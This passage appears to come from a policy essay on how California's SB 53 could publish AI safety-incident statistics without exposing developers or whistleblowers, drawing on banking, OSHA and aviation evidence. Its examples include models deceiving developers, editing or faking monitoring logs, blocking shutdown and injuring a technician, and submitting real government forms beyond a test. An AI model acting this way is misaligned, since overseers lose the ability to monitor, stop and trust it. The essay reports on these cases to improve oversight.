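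Hiding the regional totals did not end the stigma. In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) studied the period from 2014 to 2024 and found that some banks still borrowed from other banks at rates above the discount window's well after the 2020 change, including for at least a year after the 2023 bank failures. Lack of preparation does not fully explain this, because banks that overpaid during the 2023 crisis had already pledged enough collateral to get about three-quarters of the money from the window.

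This may be partly because banks still expect the Fed to name them after two years. The comparison is also imperfect. Loans between banks are unsecured, while the window requires collateral, so some banks may have paid extra to keep their collateral free. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar think this cost was negligible, because most of the collateral at the window was hard to use elsewhere.

### When the government published the names

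These studies measure what banks would pay to avoid being identified. The Great Depression shows what happened to banks that were publicly named. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency, began lending to troubled banks in February 1932 and kept their names secret. That July, Congress required it to give lawmakers the names of its borrowers. The clerk of the House of Representatives then released the lists, and *The New York Times* published the first on August 22.

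Sriya Anbil's *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017) finds that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. Vossmeyer's *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (2016) reports that an earlier version of Anbil's paper put the loss at 5% to 7% in the ratio of deposits to assets. The damage to the first banks named faded once later lists named others.

Vossmeyer studied the effect on applications, using RFC records from five states. The average number of banks applying for the first time fell 83%, from 3.45 a day before the first list appeared to 0.60 a day between then and the start of federal deposit insurance. The daily average for all applications, including repeats and renewals, fell only from 4.71 to 4.03, so most of the banks that stayed away had not applied before.

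Publicity probably did not cause the whole 83% fall. Many of the neediest banks had already applied, and the later period includes the national bank closure of March 1933. But new applications dropped soon after the first list, and the RFC's rejection rate had not changed. Using a statistical model that accounts for the previous day's applications, Vossmeyer estimates that publication raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points.

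The Fed's discount window stayed confidential throughout, so it offers a useful comparison. *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) examines banks in the Fed's Atlanta region that borrowed from either the RFC or the discount window. Relative to discount window borrowers, the named banks' loans to customers fell by 15.3 percentage points and their securities by 9.8. But the named banks were also 52% more likely to borrow from the RFC afterward. They may have needed money to replace lost deposits, and they had less secrecy to lose because they had already been named.

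Publicity also changed which banks used the RFC. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019) reports that only weaker banks kept using it, while the confidential facility attracted stronger ones. A reader would therefore have been right to think worse of a bank on a later list than of one on the first list.

Applications rose to 1.23 new banks a day once federal deposit insurance began, even though the stigma remained. Insurance made identification less harmful, without hiding anyone's name, because insured depositors had less reason to withdraw their money.

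### A loan is optional, but a filing is not

If the public identified a developer from California's report, the developer might lose customers or face lawsuits. This harm would probably be slower than a bank run, because AI developers have no depositors who can all withdraw their money in a day. The developer would usually have time to respond.

The larger difference is that a bank afraid of stigma can borrow elsewhere, while a developer with a critical safety incident has no lawful alternative to filing. All 22 US banks that suffered runs in March 2023 borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a separate group of government-sponsored lenders, while only some borrowed from the Fed, according to Sablik. A large developer that does not file faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

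A developer can still read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. It might decide that a model's deception did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk, or that it happened in a test designed to elicit it. It could also investigate slowly, since the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. The developer's lawyers may sincerely believe the narrow reading, so fear of publicity could influence many such judgments without anyone lying or deciding to break the law.

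Confidentiality might change whether a developer reports an incident. Suppose that being publicly linked to the incident would cost the developer $50 million. If the developer hides it, there is a 10% chance that it comes out anyway, which would add a $1 million penalty. Hiding the incident then costs $5.1 million on average (10% of $51 million). Filing a report costs less on average only if the chance that the report exposes the developer is below 10.2%.

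| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty | Filing is cheaper if its chance of exposing the developer is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | 10.2% |
| 10% | $10 million | 12% |
| 20% | $1 million | 20.4% |

The penalty has little effect on the threshold because it is small compared with the damage from publicity. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom. Even that fine would move the threshold only to 12%. Doubling the chance that a hidden incident comes out would double the threshold. These thresholds are based on invented figures, and they leave out the developer's sense of duty and the extra damage when the public learns of a cover-up, both of which make filing more likely.

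Confidentiality also protects a developer only from the public. Cal OES may share filings with the Attorney General, who can sue. Banks similarly fear that their supervisors will hold borrowing from the Fed's discount window against them, and Beyhaghi and Gerlach tested whether this happens. Fed and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, but only the Fed's examiners can see discount window records. After a bank borrowed, the Fed's examiners were no more likely than state examiners to downgrade it. No comparable evidence exists yet for AI developers.

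### Does confidentiality bring in more safety reports?

Direct evidence about safety reporting is thinner than the evidence about banks. For a 2005 *JAMA* article, Joel Weissman and colleagues surveyed the leaders of 203 US hospitals. 69% thought that a mandatory reporting system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents internally, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. The survey measured opinions rather than how many incidents staff reported, and the leaders had an interest in confidentiality. Leaders in states that already disclosed incidents publicly were more willing to have their hospital named (22%, against 4% to 6% elsewhere), which suggests that experience with disclosure reduces some of the fear.

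In 2001, Denmark made it an offense for air traffic controllers not to report errors, but let them report confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Sidney Dekker's *Just Culture* (2007). The rise is hard to attribute to chance, but because the law changed confidentiality, punishment and the duty to report at once, it can't be credited to confidentiality alone. SB 53 includes a duty to report and some of the confidentiality, but not the immunity.

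Companies do not always report failures, even when reports are confidential and required by law. The US offshore program meets both conditions, yet companies failed to report about half of the known valve failures in 2023. Some of those reports may be missing because of carelessness rather than fear, since an operator may not bother to file one for a worn valve.

The evidence suggests that publicity can be harmful enough to change behavior, and that systems that reduce the consequences of reporting can receive far more reports. But none of it isolates the effect of hiding a company's name when, as in California, the company must report and the regulator can still punish it.

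### Naming companies can make them safer

The main argument for naming companies is that they may take more care if they expect bad publicity. Matthew Johnson tested this in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), using data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace-safety rules. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever a facility's penalties exceeded a regional cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. Facilities just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, so Johnson could treat whether a facility got a press release as nearly random.

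After a press release about one company, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other companies' facilities in the same industry within five kilometers, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

This is better evidence on naming than any available for AI, but it may not apply to self-reported incidents. OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, so a facility could avoid publicity only by becoming safer or being lucky, whereas a developer could also avoid it by not filing. If California named every filer and the number of filings fell by 73%, nobody could tell from the count whether developers had become safer or were just reporting less.

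The deterrent might also be weaker for the few companies that already attract intense press attention. OSHA used press releases to tell local employers and workers about plants they might never have read about otherwise, whereas reporters covered OpenAI's 2026 breach without publicity from California. But when an incident stays inside a company, the state could be the only source of publicity, and the effect might be strong.

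Johnson's results apply more directly to a developer that hides an incident. If the state discovered the omission and named the developer, the developer would be punished by publicity for concealment rather than for honesty. That would also make hiding an incident less attractive in the calculation above. But if nobody outside the company had noticed the incident, the state would probably need an employee's help to discover the omission.

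### Which employees does the Attorney General count?

The Attorney General's annual report counts such disclosures, but only from covered employees, whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in early September 2025 removed protection for most of these people. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets.

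Other employees still have some protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that a company has broken the law, including SB 53, and tells the government. Only covered employees are protected when they disclose a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The statutory text on Public.Law limits the annual report to disclosures that covered employees make under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so a tip from an ordinary engineer under the general law would apparently not be counted.

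Nobody knows exactly how large the covered group is. LawAI thinks a court could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, or could include only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. To support the broad reading, LawAI quotes a definition that includes theft causing a loss of property, but the final law leaves out loss of property. The argument still works without it, because theft of weights that leads to death or injury remains a critical safety incident.

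The narrower definition therefore harmed employees by removing protection from most people in the industry and making those it still covers easier to identify. A disclosure that could have come from thousands of employees and contractors can now have come only from the much smaller group still covered.

### From five developers to one person

Suppose the Attorney General reports a single disclosure, and the five fictional developers have 60 covered employees each. Suppose also that eight of C's 60 monitor models for deceptive behavior, and that 80% of people who go to the Attorney General have already complained to their managers. If every covered employee is otherwise equally likely to be the source, each new fact shrinks the group:

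| What a reader knows | People who fit | Chance for each leading suspect |
|---|---|---|
| A covered employee made one disclosure | 300 | 0.3% |
| The employee works for C | 60 | 1.7% |
| It concerned monitoring for deception | 8 | 12.5% |
| Two of the eight had complained to managers about it | 8, with two leading suspects | 40% |
| Only one of the eight had complained | 8, with one leading suspect | 80% |

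An outsider would probably get no further than the third row. C's managers can reach the last row because they know who works on the team and who has complained. They also have the most reason to look and the power to punish the person they find.

Hiding the developer's name still helps, because it leaves C's managers unsure whether the disclosure was about C. If they thought it equally likely to concern any of the five developers, the chance that their lone complainer was the source would be 16% instead of 80%. But if the description closely matched the complaint, they would know it was about C, even if the public did not. There may also be fewer than five possible employers. In January 2026, LawAI named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

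A broader legal definition of covered employees would not help much at this stage. If each developer had 600 covered employees instead of 60, the first row would show 3,000 people, but the monitoring team would still have eight members. The topic of a disclosure can therefore reveal more about an employee than the developer's name does.

SB 53 allows an employee to warn of a danger before anyone is hurt. The topic of such a warning reveals even more about who gave it, because the few people who worked on the problem may be the only ones who knew about it.

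Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to the board each quarter. An employee can use the channel without giving a name, but managers could still compare the wording and details of the written complaint with any description that the Attorney General publishes. The language models discussed earlier could also help them match the complaint to other documents its author wrote.

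Readers could also combine the state's two annual reports. An employee might tell the Attorney General that C missed the deadline for reporting an incident, and C might then file late. If the Attorney General's report listed a disclosure about a late filing, and Cal OES's report showed when the incident happened and when C filed, readers could connect the two. C would already suspect that someone had talked, but from the reports it could learn that the person was a covered employee and what kind of problem they disclosed.

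### Why the employees' report needs stricter treatment

Only the Attorney General's report has a separate clause protecting covered employees' confidentiality. The clause does not specify who must be kept from learning an employee's identity, but it would achieve little if it did not cover the employer. The Attorney General should therefore consider whether managers could identify an employee by combining each published detail with what they already know, while Cal OES can reasonably concentrate on what the public and rival developers know.

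The clause governs the annual report, not investigations, so a request for documents about C's monitoring team could still alert managers long before any statistics appear. An employee may have to accept that risk for the state to act on the disclosure, but a published table adds further risk without helping any investigation.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Under SB 53, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The state can separately fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 1% of the maximum penalty for failing to report an incident. LawAI doubts that the fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a private lawsuit might.

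These remedies work poorly against retaliation based on suspicion. A manager who guessed the source from a table could give that person worse assignments or a poor review without mentioning the guess, and the employee would have trouble proving the connection. If the guess was wrong, the punished employee would have disclosed nothing, so it is less clear how a protection for people who disclose would apply. Some employees who do report may also be unable to sue. LawAI notes that an employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but can sue for retaliation under SB 53 only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief, which is a harder test to meet.

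Some losses are difficult for a court to repair. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told a US Senate committee that departing employees risked losing all their equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company. The San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53 does not mention such losses. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its AI ethics team after she protested a colleague's dismissal, later said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again. A specialist in catastrophic AI risk has even fewer possible employers, and those employers may hear who is suspected of reporting.

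A developer that readers identify can publish its side of the story and pay lawyers to defend it, but an employee may lose their career over a single guess about their identity, right or wrong. If that risk keeps covered employees silent, hidden incidents are less likely to come out, so developers have less reason to file reports.

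## What could the state publish that is useful and still confidential?

Legislators reading the annual report need to know whether critical safety incidents are happening, how severe they are and whether the law should change. Researchers need figures they can compare from year to year. Other developers need to know what failed and what fixed it, because their own models may have the same weakness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that people use incident reports to test whether safeguards work and to price insurance.

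Public sources do not meet these needs for incidents that stay inside a company. The public AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that it covers only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, not near misses.

The public, including businesses that buy AI services, also wants to know which models are dangerous. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters objected that an anonymized report would not identify them. A hospital choosing between products from A and D would learn from the fictional figures only that some models had deceived their developers seven times. It might distrust both products, even though D had no incidents.

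Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make the state's main argument for protected reporting in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested and which heavily influenced SB 53. They recommend that developers report harmful events to the government, which could keep the reports confidential to protect proprietary information. They warn that people often ignore even mandatory reporting rules, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works better when everyone has an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law offers incentives such as safe harbors that shield people who report from some penalties.

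Bommasani and colleagues also argue for openness. Publicity lets journalists and researchers hold companies to account, and companies have more reason to compete on safety when outsiders can compare them. They add that a developer loses little when the public learns something its competitors already know. If A's rivals have already heard about an incident, hiding A's name protects its reputation with customers but does little to protect its competitive position.

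Four possible reports on the same nine incidents would answer different questions:

| Question | Full table | Total only | General lessons | Named account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did incidents happen? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at consenting developers |
| How many? | Yes | Yes | No | Only at consenting developers |
| What kind? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| How severe? | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| What failed, and what fixed it? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
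| Which developer? | No | No | No | Yes |

### A full table

The most detailed statistical report might look like this:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behavior | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Access to weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader would learn that deception was the most common problem and that it continued all year. They would also know that both loss-of-control incidents killed or injured someone, because SB 53 requires reports of such incidents only when they do. They would not know whether one person had a minor injury or forty people died.

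C could again subtract its own loss-of-control incident to learn when the other one happened. It would also know that the other incident had hurt someone. Using the relative rates from earlier, C would estimate a 57% chance that A was responsible. Requiring at least three contributors for each nonzero count would leave only the zeros in this table.

The table would be least useful to other developers. D would know that models had deceived their developers seven times, but not how, so it would have nothing specific to check in its own systems.

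### A total only

Cal OES could instead publish one sentence:

> Cal OES reviewed nine critical safety incidents during the year.

C would no longer learn about the other loss of control. B could still work out that A had at most seven incidents, and outsiders would still be almost certain that A had at least one.

Legislators would learn too little from this version, because the total does not show whether anyone was hurt. Cal OES could fix much of this by adding, "At least one incident caused death or injury." B, D and E would learn that another developer had such an incident, but neither A nor C could tell whether the sentence referred to any incident besides its own.

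### Lessons without numbers

A third version would leave out the figures and explain what went wrong:

> Cal OES reviewed one or more critical safety incidents. A model was able to edit the activity logs that its developer used to monitor it. Developers should store these logs where models cannot change them, and should test this protection before giving a model new permissions.

This would be the most useful of the three anonymous versions for D and E, which could check their own logs that day. It would also reveal less to rivals, because A could not tell whether any other developer had filed.

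Small differences in wording can change how much a report reveals about a developer. Before the report, an outsider would put the chance that A had filed at 55%. The phrase "one or more critical safety incidents" would raise it to 69%. If Cal OES wrote "critical safety incidents" instead, readers would know that there were at least two, and the chance would rise to 82%.

A lesson could also identify a developer. OpenAI's agents faked activity logs during the Hugging Face breach, so many readers would connect a lesson about logs with OpenAI. Cal OES could reduce this risk by mixing lessons from filings with lessons from published research, without saying which are which. Readers then couldn't be sure that a particular lesson came from an incident, but they would also have less reason to treat it as evidence of a real failure.

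Researchers and legislators could not see a trend, since Cal OES could publish the same text after one incident or nine. It is also doubtful whether a report without figures would contain the "aggregated information" that SB 53 requires. The lessons may be unreliable too. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that transparency efforts will remain unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analyzing AI incidents.

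Cal OES could publish the total and the lessons together, as long as it did not connect any lesson to a date or type of incident. Publishing both would meet more of its readers' needs than publishing either alone.

### A named account

Suppose A agreed to let the public read about its incidents:

> Developer A reported six incidents. The most serious happened in the third quarter, when a model in internal use ignored a command to stop and injured a technician. A found that the model could block its own shutdown command. A removed that ability and checked its other models for the same flaw.

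The hospital could now ask A about the fix before buying its product. But SB 53's anonymity requirement has no exception for developers that consent to being identified, so this account would probably have to appear outside the annual report, perhaps on A's website.

Developers already publish some accounts like this. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had tried to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer writes that it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. Other developers could learn from this account to check what their own models do when a test page fails to load, which they could not have learned from an entry in a table.

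Named accounts are limited because each developer decides whether to give one. Bommasani told CalMatters that only three of 13 AI companies his group had recently studied regularly reported incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. A reader who relied on voluntary accounts could easily mistake the most open company for the most dangerous.

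### How one developer's consent can expose another

A developer can consent to publish its own record, but the same information helps readers narrow down who was behind the remaining incidents. Suppose Cal OES published the counts by type, including two loss-of-control incidents, and some developers then published their full records. With the relative rates used earlier, an outsider would estimate the chance that C had a loss-of-control incident as follows:

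| Developers that publish their records | Loss-of-control incidents left | Chance that C had one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 23% |
| A | 1 | 25% |
| A and B | 1 | 50% |
| A, B and D | 1 | 67% |
| A, B, D and E | 1 | 100% |

A's announcement hardly changes the estimate for C. B's announcement that it had no loss-of-control incidents doubles the estimate, because it rules out the most likely remaining candidate. C never agreed to these announcements and may not know that the others plan to publish.

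Consent also changes which totals are safe to publish. A waiver from A makes the total of 9 safe at *p* = 20 only if A keeps its count private. If A publishes it, C can subtract A's six incidents and its own one from the total and learn that B had at most two. B had exactly two, so the total would no longer be safe to publish.

Cal OES should therefore test its figures as if every consenting developer's filings were already public. It could also ask all five developers for consent before the year begins. A refusal would then reveal nothing about that year's incidents, because none would have happened yet. But few developers would agree in advance to have their accidents publicized, and the filings of those that did could still expose the others.

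### Fuller versions for fewer readers

Cal OES could privately give lawmakers more detail, since SB 53 already allows it to send filings to the Legislature. Lawmakers could then read what failed and who was responsible, though CalMatters notes that these copies may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets.

A confidential version would help legislators decide whether to change the law, but it would not help them explain their decision. A member who wanted to ban a dangerous practice would have to persuade colleagues and voters without describing the incident that prompted the ban. A document sent to all 120 legislators and their staff would also be likely to leak. Cal OES could brief a few committee leaders instead and agree with them on a short public statement.

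Researchers could read the filings in a supervised room, as one of the proposals in the *Sander* bar exam case would have allowed, and Cal OES could check their findings before publication. Nine incidents are too few for most statistical work, so the researchers would mainly compare descriptions and look for common causes. SB 53 does not list outside researchers as recipients of the filings, so the Legislature would probably have to authorize this access.

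Choosing the researchers would be difficult because experts often move between research institutes, government and AI companies. Ziosi and colleagues list people who worked on Carnegie's November 2026 report about implementing SB 53, including one who now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at Cal OES. A researcher who had read C's filings might work for A the following year. A confidentiality agreement could forbid them to share what they had read, but it would be hard to enforce if they just knew which problems to look for.

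An annual report would warn other developers much too late. Bommasani and colleagues suggest letting agencies share anonymized findings with the industry when other developers would benefit. They point out that different models often have the same vulnerabilities, and a prompt that bypasses one model's safeguards can work on many others.

Such a warning would go to the readers most able to guess its source. If Cal OES warned only B, D and E about a flaw, they would suspect A or C. Cal OES should send every warning to all five developers, including the one that reported the problem. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest using one system to share both incident information and flaws found by outside researchers. A warning would then not prove that any developer had an incident.

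Developers can also warn one another or brief officials without filing anything. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, distinguishes this voluntary exchange from formal incident reporting. The exchange may include early findings from a company's own tests, and the participants agree on what is useful to share. This could bring in information that no law requires companies to disclose, but the public could not tell whether anyone had shared a serious problem.

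### A written review before release

Whichever version Cal OES chooses, it could check the draft for clues before publishing it. SB 53 does not require a written review, but one might work like this:

1. Before counting the year's incidents, decide which categories and periods the report will use.
2. Subtract each developer's filings from the published figures, then each pair's, and write down what the remainder reveals.
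3. Search news stories, company statements and other governments' reports for events that match the draft. Repeat the search with a language model.
4. Ask staff who have not read the filings to guess which developers filed, first without the draft and then with it.
5. Record why the office published or withheld each detail.

Deciding on the format early matters because the choice of format can reveal how many developers filed, just as a blank cell can. Deciding early also makes it harder for officials to choose whichever version looks best that year.

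The second step is easy with so few developers. Five developers form ten pairs, so covering each developer and each pair takes only 15 subtractions. In the fourth step, Cal OES should measure how much the draft improves the guesses, not how often they are right, because A is the obvious guess even without the draft.

Each developer could also check passages based on its own filing for details that would help an attacker. Cal OES should show the developer only those passages, because the whole draft would give it an early look at its rivals' incidents. The developer should not be able to veto a passage merely because it is embarrassing.

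### Would more filings protect anyone?

Several proposals would give Cal OES more incidents to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). It also recommends requiring reports on incidents during training, testing and internal use.

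Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They say that early choices, including how officials should sort and prioritize incident information, will shape the system for years.

The state's own recommendations, released on November 18, 2026, include expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the announcement does not specify which events developers would have to report. The recommendations would also let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. Customers of a widely used model would notice a shutdown at once, so no wording in the annual report could keep the developer anonymous.

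The federal FRONTIER bill could have a similar effect on the number of filings. Three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident would require no harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

More filings would protect developers only if they came from enough of them. Suppose a wider definition added 20 incidents to the fictional year. The developers might have four each, or A might have all 20 because it monitors its models most closely:

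| | A | B | C | D | E | Total | B's error in estimating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current definition | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 16.7% |
| 20 more, spread evenly | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 130% |
| 20 more, all at A | 26 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 3.8% |

The total is 29 in both cases. When the new incidents are spread evenly, B can conclude only that A had at most 23, far above the true figure of 10. When A has them all, B can estimate A's count more accurately than under the current definition.

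An even spread would also make filing less embarrassing. If all five developers reported near misses every year, readers would learn little about C from knowing that it had filed. Near misses might be common enough to show a trend. But, as with Tesla's crash counts, a gap between A and the others could reflect better monitoring.

GovAI recommends testing safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports, which might persuade more developers to file. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, and a requirement to share the lessons across the industry. Investigators could learn far more about what failed than SB 53's "short and plain statement" provides, but the more they published, the easier it would be to identify the developer.

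A wider law could also cover more companies. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1, the December 2026 bill to strengthen SB 53, would extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the process of building models. This would give limited protection, because the new companies would probably be smaller. If five more developers joined the fictional group, each with the same low incident rate as D and E, the chance that a single incident came from A would fall from 50% to 38%, and A would still be the most likely source.

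Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to businesses that deploy models, partly because the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn what goes wrong. Cal OES might then receive reports from hundreds of businesses. To protect developers, it would still have to count how many developers' models were involved, because a hundred reports from hospitals and banks could all concern one developer's model.

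A law can also widen too quickly. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow set of harms and revising it as reports arrive, because overly broad rules can bury important reports among trivial ones. Cal OES could avoid this by counting near misses separately from critical safety incidents, but the original nine incidents would then be in a separate count again, with the same three contributors. Near misses can hide the source of a serious incident only if Cal OES combines the two counts, and legislators would then be unable to tell how many incidents were serious.
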